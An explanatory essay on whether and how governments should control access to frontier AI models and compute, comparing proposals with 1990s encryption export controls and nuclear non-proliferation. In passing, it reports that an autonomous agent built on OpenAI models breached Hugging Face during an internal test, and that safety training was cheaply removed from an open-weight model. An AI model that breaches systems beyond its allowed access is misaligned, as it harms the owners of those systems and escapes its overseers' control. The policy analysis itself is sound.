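# Government Control of Access to Frontier AI and Compute: The Arguments and the Comparison with Arms Control

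## What governments could control, and the two sides of the argument

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Companies build these models with compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. Governments have begun to decide who may buy those chips, and who may build, sell and use the models. Supporters of control think frontier models are dangerous enough for states to treat them like weapons. Opponents say this would give the state and a few favoured companies control of a decisive resource.

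Three bills in the US Congress, one of them still a discussion draft, would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is licensing, which forbids an activity unless a public authority has first given permission. Hashim and colleagues add that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An arrangement that is voluntary on paper but that companies cannot refuse in practice is usually called de facto licensing.

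### From the chip factory to the user

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Most AI developers rent the chips in data centres run by cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. To train a model, the developer runs vast amounts of data through thousands of chips, which adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Further training makes the model more useful. The trained model is a file, which the developer can keep on its own servers and sell access to, or publish as an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter.

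A state can intervene at every step. The fullest list of options is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. For chip factories, they discuss putting an identifier on each chip, capping annual production, and creating a public reserve that would buy most new chips and release them in batches. They admit that a cap would raise prices and hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute.

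At the point of sale, a government could require sellers and resellers to record each transfer in a registry. It could also use export controls, which restrict the supply of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. The United States did this in October 2022, when it banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. Members of both parties now want tighter limits in the year-end defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

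Data centres are well suited to registration and know-your-customer rules, which require a seller to identify its buyers and report or refuse some of them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since repealed, required companies to report very large clusters of chips. It also directed the Commerce Department to write know-your-customer rules covering foreigners who rented enough compute for a frontier training run.

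The same order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations (the total calculations in a training run) and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, the European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵. A government could also ban large runs outright. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a plan in which states prohibit training above a threshold and move all but small clusters into monitored data centres. Some American legislators favour a ban on superintelligence itself, meaning AI beyond human-level intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

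Governments have weaker controls once a model's weights exist. They can order the developer to protect the weights from theft or forbid it to publish them. Before release, they can also require tests or a licence for either the model or the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes charters that would license the company.

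Once a system is in use, governments can still impose liability, ban particular applications, and order shutdowns. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or stop a system that cost over $100 million in compute to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so a power that applies only during use can miss what happens in the developer's own laboratory.

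### Why regulators start with compute

The standard argument for making compute the main lever comes from Sastry and colleagues, who credit Hwang (2018) as among the first to see compute's importance. They base the argument on four properties of compute.

- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone adds cooling. Satellites can see the buildings.
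- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. Data, algorithms and weights, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Nobody can do the same for the talent of researchers.
- **Supply chain concentration.** In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI processors, and ASML had no competitor at all in its most advanced machines.

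The paper rates compute high on all four properties, and a trained model low on both detectability and quantifiability. So a regulator who wants to influence the model has reason to act on the chips first. But satellites may miss an underground data centre, and finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner runs there.

The more serious problem is that developers keep needing less compute for the same result. BlueDot Impact cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed to train a model of given capability halves every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the low end of that range, or in about seven months at the high end. Models as capable as those a fixed threshold once covered would then fall below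 it.

Training compute is also a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities than it used to be. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers and that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Its performance came partly from extra compute at the time of use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that its training compute almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view among researchers that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own for a regulatory regime.

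Sastry and colleagues have a partial answer. Although a given capability gets cheaper, the cost of reaching the frontier has kept rising, so the few developers with the most compute will probably still reach each new capability first. On this view, controlling compute can delay the spread of a dangerous capability and give people time to prepare defences. Delaying the spread is a more modest aim than preventing it, and probably a more realistic one.

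### The case for control

The argument for control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A frontier model could cause severe harm, because someone misuses it or because its makers lose control of it.
2. Nobody could repair or compensate for some of that harm afterwards.
3. Penalties after the event, and rules on use, would not reliably prevent it.
4. Therefore a state should require permission in advance.

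To support the first premise, advocates point to biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The Hugging Face breach makes the last risk harder to dismiss. Company heads also give alarming odds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). This is one informed person's judgement, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check it against.

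The second premise explains why ordinary law might not be enough. Governments usually prefer to fine or tax harm after it happens. Sastry and colleagues make an exception for harm so large that no one could pay for it, and they would use compute controls only for harm of that kind. Barnett adds that once a dangerous model exists and rivals know of it, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy has been deleted. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive.

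The third premise depends on how many chips are needed to train a model and to run it. Barnett writes that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. An inspector who waits until the model is in use must therefore look almost everywhere. Thieves and hostile states also have little reason to fear the regulator's fines.

The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. The premises show that some precaution is needed beforehand, but it could be a duty to report, an outside audit or better security. The case for a licence also depends on the authority being able to recognise a dangerous model before it does damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt this, since researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They want regulation to gather evidence first. Barnett is far more worried,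 but he also asks for less than a licence today. He wants governments to keep the ability to restrain development later, at fairly small cost now.

### The case against control

Opponents start from the same belief that AI is extraordinarily powerful:

1. AI is a general source of power, useful in business, war, policing and politics alike.
2. Whoever controls access to frontier models and compute therefore controls much of that power.
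3. Officials will abuse such control, or established companies will capture it and use it against rivals.
4. With AI at their disposal, rulers could disable the checks that normally end such abuse and stay in power permanently.
5. Therefore states should not control access.

The fear is that power will become concentrated in so few hands that everyone else can no longer check it. Sastry and colleagues, whose paper advocates cite in support of control, warn that central authority over compute could entrench authoritarian regimes, suppress dissent and invite regulatory capture, where companies get the regulator to serve their interests. They cite Thierer (2023) and Howard (2023) on these dangers, and Caplan (2008) on the worst case, an oppressive government with a monopoly on the technology. They also write that society rarely entrusts policymakers with the power to set the pace of a whole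 technical field.

The second premise is not enough to support the opponents' case, because much of the power would remain in a few private hands even if the state stayed out. In 2024, three cloud companies dominated the market outside China, and one manufacturer made most of the advanced chips. Opponents can fairly reply that Amazon, unlike a state, has no police force, and that a regulator allied with Amazon would be worse than either alone.

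How far the third premise holds depends on the instrument. A reporting duty gives officials information, a licence gives them a veto, and a public chip reserve lets them choose who gets compute. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware, review thresholds at least yearly, and write judicial review and whistleblower protection into the law. Keeping the scope narrow looked easy when they wrote, because they estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

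But falling compute needs undermine this safeguard as well as the thresholds. If smaller and smaller clusters can train a dangerous model, regulators have to monitor those clusters too. BlueDot Impact, which favours compute governance, accepts that the controls would probably have to become stricter, increasing the risks to privacy and of concentrated power. This seems to be the opponents' best argument, because it applies even to a regulator with good intentions.

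Their fourth premise is the most speculative, because no government has yet used AI to make itself permanent. But no model has yet caused an irreversible catastrophe either, so both sides are asking for precautions against something that has never happened. Someone who fears both outcomes has reason to prefer measures that reveal what developers are doing over measures that let an official choose among developers.

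### Four kinds of weapons control

Both sides reach for comparisons with weapons, and they often run together four quite different arrangements.

| Kind | Who sets the limit | Whom it binds | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | Rival states, together | The rivals themselves | A treaty that caps training runs in America and China |
| Non-proliferation | States that have a technology, often with states that agree to forgo it | Chiefly those who do not yet have it | An agreement to keep advanced chips from further countries |
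| Export control | One state, or several acting in parallel | Its own exporters, and no other state | American limits on chip sales to China |
| Domestic gun control | One state, by its own law | People and firms under its jurisdiction | A licence to release a model |

Arms control usually depends on verification, or checking that the other parties keep the agreement. For AI, Barnett writes, each state would have to convince its rivals that it isn't hiding a significant stock of chips, even on military sites. Agreements can also take a long time to reach. Governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, almost two decades after the first nuclear test. A domestic licence doesn't require agreement with other states, but it also doesn't stop a foreign rival from training the same model in its own country. Because of these differences, we can learn little about licences from the success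 of a treaty, or about treaties from the failure of a gun law.

Export control can work against other kinds of control. A country cut off from foreign chips has more reason to build its own chip factories, as Sastry and colleagues note of China. If it succeeds, the supply chain becomes less concentrated and a later treaty becomes harder to verify.

### Testing a comparison

Comparing AI with weapons is useful only to the extent that AI shares the features that made control of those weapons work. Chips, for instance, do not give off radiation as uranium does, so control methods that depend on radiation will not work for them.

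Americium, a radioactive metal, shows how the test works. BlueDot Impact points out that it could be used in a dirty bomb and is strictly licensed, yet ordinary smoke detectors contain it. Governments can control americium strictly without burdening households because a dangerous amount is far more than a household would have, and because nobody can copy the metal.

Large training runs share the first feature. Sastry and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $100 million at the cloud rates of the time, far more than any household could afford. Weights share neither feature. One copy contains the whole model, and researchers needed only $200 and a single chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The analogy therefore supports a threshold for training runs, but not the idea that a licence could contain a model after publication.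 Even for training runs the analogy needs a correction, because the dangerous quantity of compute falls from year to year, unlike that of americium.

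## Encryption treated as a weapon in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone sending it abroad needed an arms export licence. In January 2000 the government dropped most of these controls. How far this history counts against controlling AI depends on why the government dropped them.

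### The book and the floppy disk

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President designate "defense articles", which make up the United States Munitions List. Cryptographic software was on the list alongside tanks, body armour and radar, as Judge Charles Richey explained in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). American agencies intercepted foreign communications, and officials expected the spread of good encryption to make that harder. Americans could use whatever encryption they liked at home.

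An exporter who was unsure whether the list covered a product asked the State Department for a ruling. If the list did cover it, the exporter had to register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence, or face severe civil and criminal penalties, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a case page by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, asked the State Department for a ruling on *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The book printed the source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, for several strong encryption programs. In under three weeks the department answered that it had no authority over the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. He appealed twice within the department and had lost both times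 by June 1995. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), Karn mocked the government for apparently believing that foreigners couldn't type in the code from the book.

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail, was a much bigger problem for the government. Phil Zimmermann released it in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for years, then dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which was legal to export. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

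### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the encryption key. This would let people have strong encryption while the state kept access to their messages. The National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip to do this for telephone calls. Every chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent the temporary key for that call, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority could collect the two halves, recover the temporary key and listen.

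In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but was designed to let police decrypt them. Each transmission included data that the police needed to decrypt the call, but the check protecting that data had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try forgeries until one passed, then make encrypted calls that the police could not open. Few people outside government bought phones with the chip.

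The administration tried again with "key recovery", which applied a similar idea to software. In the Federal Register (1996), the Commerce Department described a plan for a worldwide key management system. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, treated this as a new Clipper and objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that key recovery would set up global government surveillance without privacy safeguards.

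### Three lawsuits and two changes of the rules

Karn sued over his disk and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List, though Karn could still bring constitutional claims. On those, Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech extended to the code. He found that the government was restricting the code because of what it could do on a computer, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Courts uphold such a restriction if it serves an important government interest and goes no further than necessary, and Richey thought this one did. When Karn objected that the code was already available abroad, Richey called that a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which a court should not second-guess.

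In November 1996, President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) set the terms for moving civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules. In a memorandum of the same day, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), he cited widespread civilian use and the economic importance of the market. Exporters were no longer treated as arms dealers, but they still needed licences, and Clinton specified that officials could refuse one even if foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere. In *Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the appeal court for the D.C. Circuit then returned Karn's case for reconsideration under the new rules without deciding the constitutional questions.

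Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student at Berkeley he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages, partly to make a political argument. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a value that nobody can feasibly reverse. Snuffle showed how to build encryption from such a function, and Bernstein thought this made the distinction absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, an academic paper about it, or instructions in plain English. It dropped this requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

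District Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein under both the old rules and the new ones. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeal panel agreed, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. In her view, code kept its protection as speech even though it could also run a machine. The court therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow.

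Fletcher also found the licensing procedure badly deficient. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had to decide within 90 days unless they referred the application to the President, in which case there was no time limit. No court could review a final refusal. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought that source code was mainly a tool and that most people who received it wanted to encrypt messages rather than discuss cryptography.

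The ruling was narrow. Fletcher did not decide whether object code counted as speech, and she pointed out that the government had not claimed publication would directly and immediately endanger national security. The ruling also lasted less than five months. In September the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before more judges, though it never did. Chief Judge Procter Hug's order for the rehearing, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion.

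In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* let companies sell any encryption product to private customers abroad, usually after a technical review. Programmers could publish open source code without review if they sent the Bureau the code's web address. The Bureau kept embargoes on seven countries and still required licences to sell specialised products to foreign governments. Karn let his case end as moot because he had in practice got what he wanted.

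Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had sued because he wanted to post encryption code on his course website. Three months after the relaxation, Chief Judge Boyce Martin held for the Sixth Circuit in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. National security can outweigh this protection, he wrote, but only if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. He sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption controls passed that test.

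Bernstein's suit ended in 2003, when Patel dismissed it after the government promised not to enforce parts of the rules. That left Junger's as the leading case, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). Source code therefore has First Amendment protection in the Sixth Circuit, but no appeals court ruling against the encryption controls survived. In 2001 the Second Circuit also recognised computer code as speech, but still upheld an order banning the posting of a program that unlocked DVDs. These rulings treat code as speech that the state may sometimes restrict.

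### Why the controls gave way

Free copying, foreign supply, commercial demand and constitutional law all pushed the government to relax its controls on encryption. These pressures do not apply equally to AI. The table shows how each applies to published weights, hosted models (which the developer keeps on its own servers) and chips.

| Explanation | Published weights | Hosted models | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
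| Free copying | Applies | Applies only if someone steals or leaks the weights | Does not apply |
| Foreign supply | Applies if foreign developers can match the model | Applies if foreign providers can match the model | Applies slowly, because factories take years to build |
| Commercial demand | Applies in part | Applies | Applies |
| Constitutional law | Unsettled | Probably weak | Weak |

**Ease of copying.** Karn's code had been on foreign websites for years while his disk remained under export control. Finished weights are just as easy to copy, but a large model needs far better hardware than the home computers that ran PGP, and chips have to be manufactured one by one. Exporting weights as a printed book would not work, since a terabyte would fill 200 million pages at 5,000 characters each. A company that hosts its model sends customers answers and keeps the weights. It can record what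 customers do and cut them off, and they have no chip to tamper with. A state that can compel the company therefore gets better access than Clipper would have given it.

The regulators eventually accepted the point about copying. The Bureau's successor stopped regulating certain public encryption programs, even as object code, because anyone could already download them, according to a notice quoted in Visual Compliance's *publicly available mass market encryption software*.

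The mathematics behind much strong encryption was public, so a competent programmer in any country could write the software. Training a frontier AI model also requires scarce chips, so foreign equivalents appear more slowly. Once a foreign equivalent exists, an American limit on model weights or hosted access may only send customers to the foreign supplier. American chips are harder to replace, because a rival supplier would need advanced factories and ASML's lithography machines.

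The export controls failed to contain PGP, but they did constrain companies. Mass-market products approved for export had often used keys of 40 or 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try, so a 64-bit key takes about 17 million times as many guesses as a 40-bit one. The Center for Democracy and Technology complained that the rules left international communications vulnerable because the dominant American manufacturers had to comply with them. Companies also feared that the European Union would free its own exporters from controls first. In the 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration promised to keep American companies from falling behind if the EU did so.

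Sellers of chips and hosted models have a similar interest in foreign customers, but a developer who gives model weights away has less revenue at stake. Encryption also mainly protects its users, so weakening it exposed ordinary customers to thieves and spies. This argument against controls applies only in part to AI.

In September 1999, four months after Fletcher's constitutional ruling, the White House announced that it would relax export controls on encryption. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* describes a government strategy of softening the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The timing is consistent with that account, but also with a response to commercial pressure.

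A court might not extend the same protection to weights. Fletcher and Martin relied on the fact that programmers read source code. Nobody reads billions of numerical parameters as text, so weights look more like object code, and Fletcher left undecided whether object code is protected. A licensing requirement for publishing weights would also be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt judicial review. Controls on chips and hosted services mostly regulate goods and business, although Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* sets out an argument that limits on AI computation would restrict expression.

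The ease of copying encryption software and the demand for it were probably the main reasons the US relaxed its export controls. The 2000 rule was loosest for open source code and retail products, which were the hardest to contain, and strictest for specialised sales to foreign governments. But Bernstein, Junger and Karn had all sued over source code, so the lawsuits could also explain part of that pattern.

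### Two readings of the precedent

Opponents of AI controls can argue that the government restricted encryption code for years, failed to contain it and threatened liberty by trying. It investigated a programmer, made academics ask permission to publish and proposed to hold the keys to private conversations. Fletcher cited evidence that people in the field were censoring themselves for fear of losing future licences. Meanwhile, the foreign targets whose messages the government wanted to read could download strong encryption.

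Supporters of government control can reply that the encryption precedent applies only to goods that can be made without scarce physical inputs, such as Bernstein's Snuffle. A frontier developer needs thousands of scarce chips, so a state can intervene before the model exists.

This reply is convincing for training, but it fails once someone publishes or steals the weights. It also doesn't answer the worry about liberty, since Fletcher's objection to officials having unlimited discretion applies whether or not people can evade the controls. A bottleneck may even make such discretion more dangerous, because a developer denied chips may have no other supplier, whereas foreigners who could not get Karn's disk could find the code elsewhere.

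## Proposals for a nuclear-style agency or treaty for AI

Many people who want to control AI look to the nuclear precedent, with advanced chips in place of uranium, because only nine states have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first nuclear explosion. Uranium also cannot be copied, whereas encryption software escaped control because anyone could copy it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, have both proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities.

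### How nuclear control works

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235. Centrifuges raise that share to about 3–5% for most power stations and to around 90% for bombs. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a special plant has to extract it from the used fuel.

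President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the agency opened in 1957. Its job was to spread the benefits of nuclear technology while ensuring, as far as it could, that its help did not serve military ends. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, five states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and in return got access to peaceful nuclear technology. Members also agreed not to export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards covered the material. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making group, says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that most states value the agency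 for its help with peaceful uses ranging from radiotherapy to power plants.

The inspections resemble an audit. Each state reports how much nuclear material every facility holds and records what goes in and out. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect a loss of that size before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains that routine inspections can expose secret work by detecting even the tiniest traces of these materials.

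Afina and Lewis judge the IAEA's record extraordinarily good, apart from Iraq and North Korea. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. After the programme was discovered, the IAEA drew up additional protocols, which let inspectors look beyond the sites a state declares. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons, though Israel has never admitted it.

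In 2023 Afina and Lewis still counted Iran among the successes. Two years later Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) recounts. Evidently neither government thought inspections were enough. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) also points out that technology and trained staff from Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear technology for peaceful use, sometimes ended up in weapons programmes.

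Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since countries such as Japan and West Germany also had American protection.

### A full plan for AI

The most complete translation of this system to AI comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, who was also a co-author of the compute paper by Sastry and colleagues. He starts with national law, which would tighten in four steps:

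1. **Training.** A developer tells the government before it starts a run above a threshold, at first 10²⁶ operations. Later it has to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do. Eventually it may need approval.
2. **Security.** A developer reports how it protects its weights, and the requirements rise until it can resist a hostile state. When Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.
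3. **Data centres.** Owners of large clusters report how customers use them. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.
4. **Release.** Developers share their safety tests, outside bodies then run their own, and a regulator can eventually refuse to let a model out.

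A company that refused these terms could not buy enough chips to train a frontier model, so the plan's reporting duties would in effect become a licensing system.

The second part is an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would set standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits. Government AI safety institutes would first test models and agree on methods, and international summits would turn those methods into common standards. The agency would then check whether companies had kept their promises, try out remote monitoring, and finally inspect the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen racks of chips for tampering. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s.

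The third part, a Secure Chips Agreement, corresponds to the NPT. It would start with the chip identifiers and registry described earlier, which would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next, each holder of a chip would become responsible for it until it passed to the next holder, and auditors would make random checks. Manufacturers would then build controls into the chips. A chip's response time can show whether the chip is roughly where its owner claims, because signals take longer to travel further. Other features could stop buyers from linking chips into large clusters, or shut a chip down unless it kept receiving a signed certificate.

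In the last step, members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks the threat would work because chips go out of date so fast that no country could rely on a stockpile. Members would also have a motive to enforce it, since an unregulated "compute haven" could undercut their companies and weaken their security. He adds an optional fourth institution, a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the big companies would train frontier models. He thinks this would be harder to achieve than a private or national project.

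Belfield accepts that the agreement would reward smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He also expects China to stay out of the agency, at least at first, because of mutual hostility and fears of espionage. He argues that China would still be better off than under current American export controls, since it could regain access by proving compliance.

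China's absence is a bigger departure from the NPT than Belfield acknowledges. The NPT recognised China and the Soviet Union as nuclear powers, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement would ask the second AI power to qualify for supplies from its rivals. An older precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946 and which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it looked like a way of preserving American dominance. Without China, Belfield's plan is non-proliferation by a club of suppliers and leaves the main rivalry unregulated.

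Some of what the plan depended on is also gone. Belfield relied on Biden's executive order, which has since been repealed, and on the AI summits. Dodge and Hochberg recount that Vice President JD Vance announced at the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

### What researchers use the analogy for

Belfield treats nuclear institutions as templates, but most researchers are more cautious. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs, then checked the reference lists of those she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear case. She excluded works that engaged too little with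 nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular AI uses such as autonomous weapons.

The works fall into four problem areas, one of which is the early years of a powerful technology, including attempts to keep it secret. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on fission, with at best limited success, and Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Ord (2022) concludes from this that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.

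Another group of papers deals with strategy between rival states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states track chips as they track fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons, to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states. It predicts that the great powers will restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which spending on safety can raise the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

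The third area is international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is often proposed as a model, but critics often cite its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies and the lack of agreement about the danger. Work in the fourth area, domestic safety regulation, is more optimistic. It borrows from the rules for nuclear power stations, such as the duty to show in advance that risks stay below a set level and to report accidents and near misses.

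Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since statesmen once took the Baruch Plan seriously. This seems right, but it is a modest defence. Learning that an inspection system won't transfer helps a researcher, but a government that needs such a system still doesn't have one. Her selection rules also favour authors who already found the nuclear case worth studying, so the review is better evidence of how people use the analogy than of whether they should use it.

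### Enriched uranium and AI chips

Whether chips can play the part of uranium depends on particular features, and they don't all point the same way.

| Feature | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Mainly electricity and bombs | Almost any task that AI can do, civil or military |
| Visibility | Radioactive traces, even from tiny amounts | No such traces, but large clusters need conspicuous buildings and power |
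| Producers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list | One to three companies at many steps |
| Substitutes | Plutonium | Older or foreign chips in larger numbers, and better algorithms |
| Small quantities | Below a certain mass, no bomb | Too few to train a frontier model, but enough to run one |
| Who must be watched | Enrichment plants, reactors and fuel handlers | Chip makers and data centres, and perhaps their customers |

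Belfield stresses in his comparison of the two supply chains that chips are easier to control than uranium when it comes to producers. Visibility, substitutes and small quantities are all easier to deal with for uranium. But the most serious objection to the analogy comes from the first and last rows of the table taken together.

When critics call strict compute controls draconian, supporters often point out that states already control uranium strictly without oppressing anyone. But uranium in bulk has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity, unlike uranium itself, is useful for nearly everything. Inspectors only need to follow the uranium as far as the power station. They don't need to know whether the electricity runs a hospital or a forger's printing press, because nobody can make a bomb from electricity.

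AI chips are themselves general-purpose goods, and the same hardware can design a medicine, run a shop's accounts or train a dangerous model. A regulator who wants to prevent only the dangerous uses must find out how people are using their chips, and doing so at the scale some propose would intrude on the privacy of individuals and whole industries. Nobody has yet found a technical method to identify excessively risky computations while preserving other users' privacy, and there is no real precedent for one in the history of computing.

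Another concern besides privacy, discussed earlier, is that rulers could use such control to stay in power for good. That danger grows if democratic checks are already weakening, as they are in several countries. A permanent tyranny with vast suffering might even be worse than extinction. Whether slowing AI down makes the world safer therefore depends on how governments do it. Some export controls and know-your-customer rules may well be justified despite their drawbacks. But the risks grow with the severity of the controls, and anyone who proposes severe ones should weigh those risks against the catastrophe the controls are supposed to prevent.

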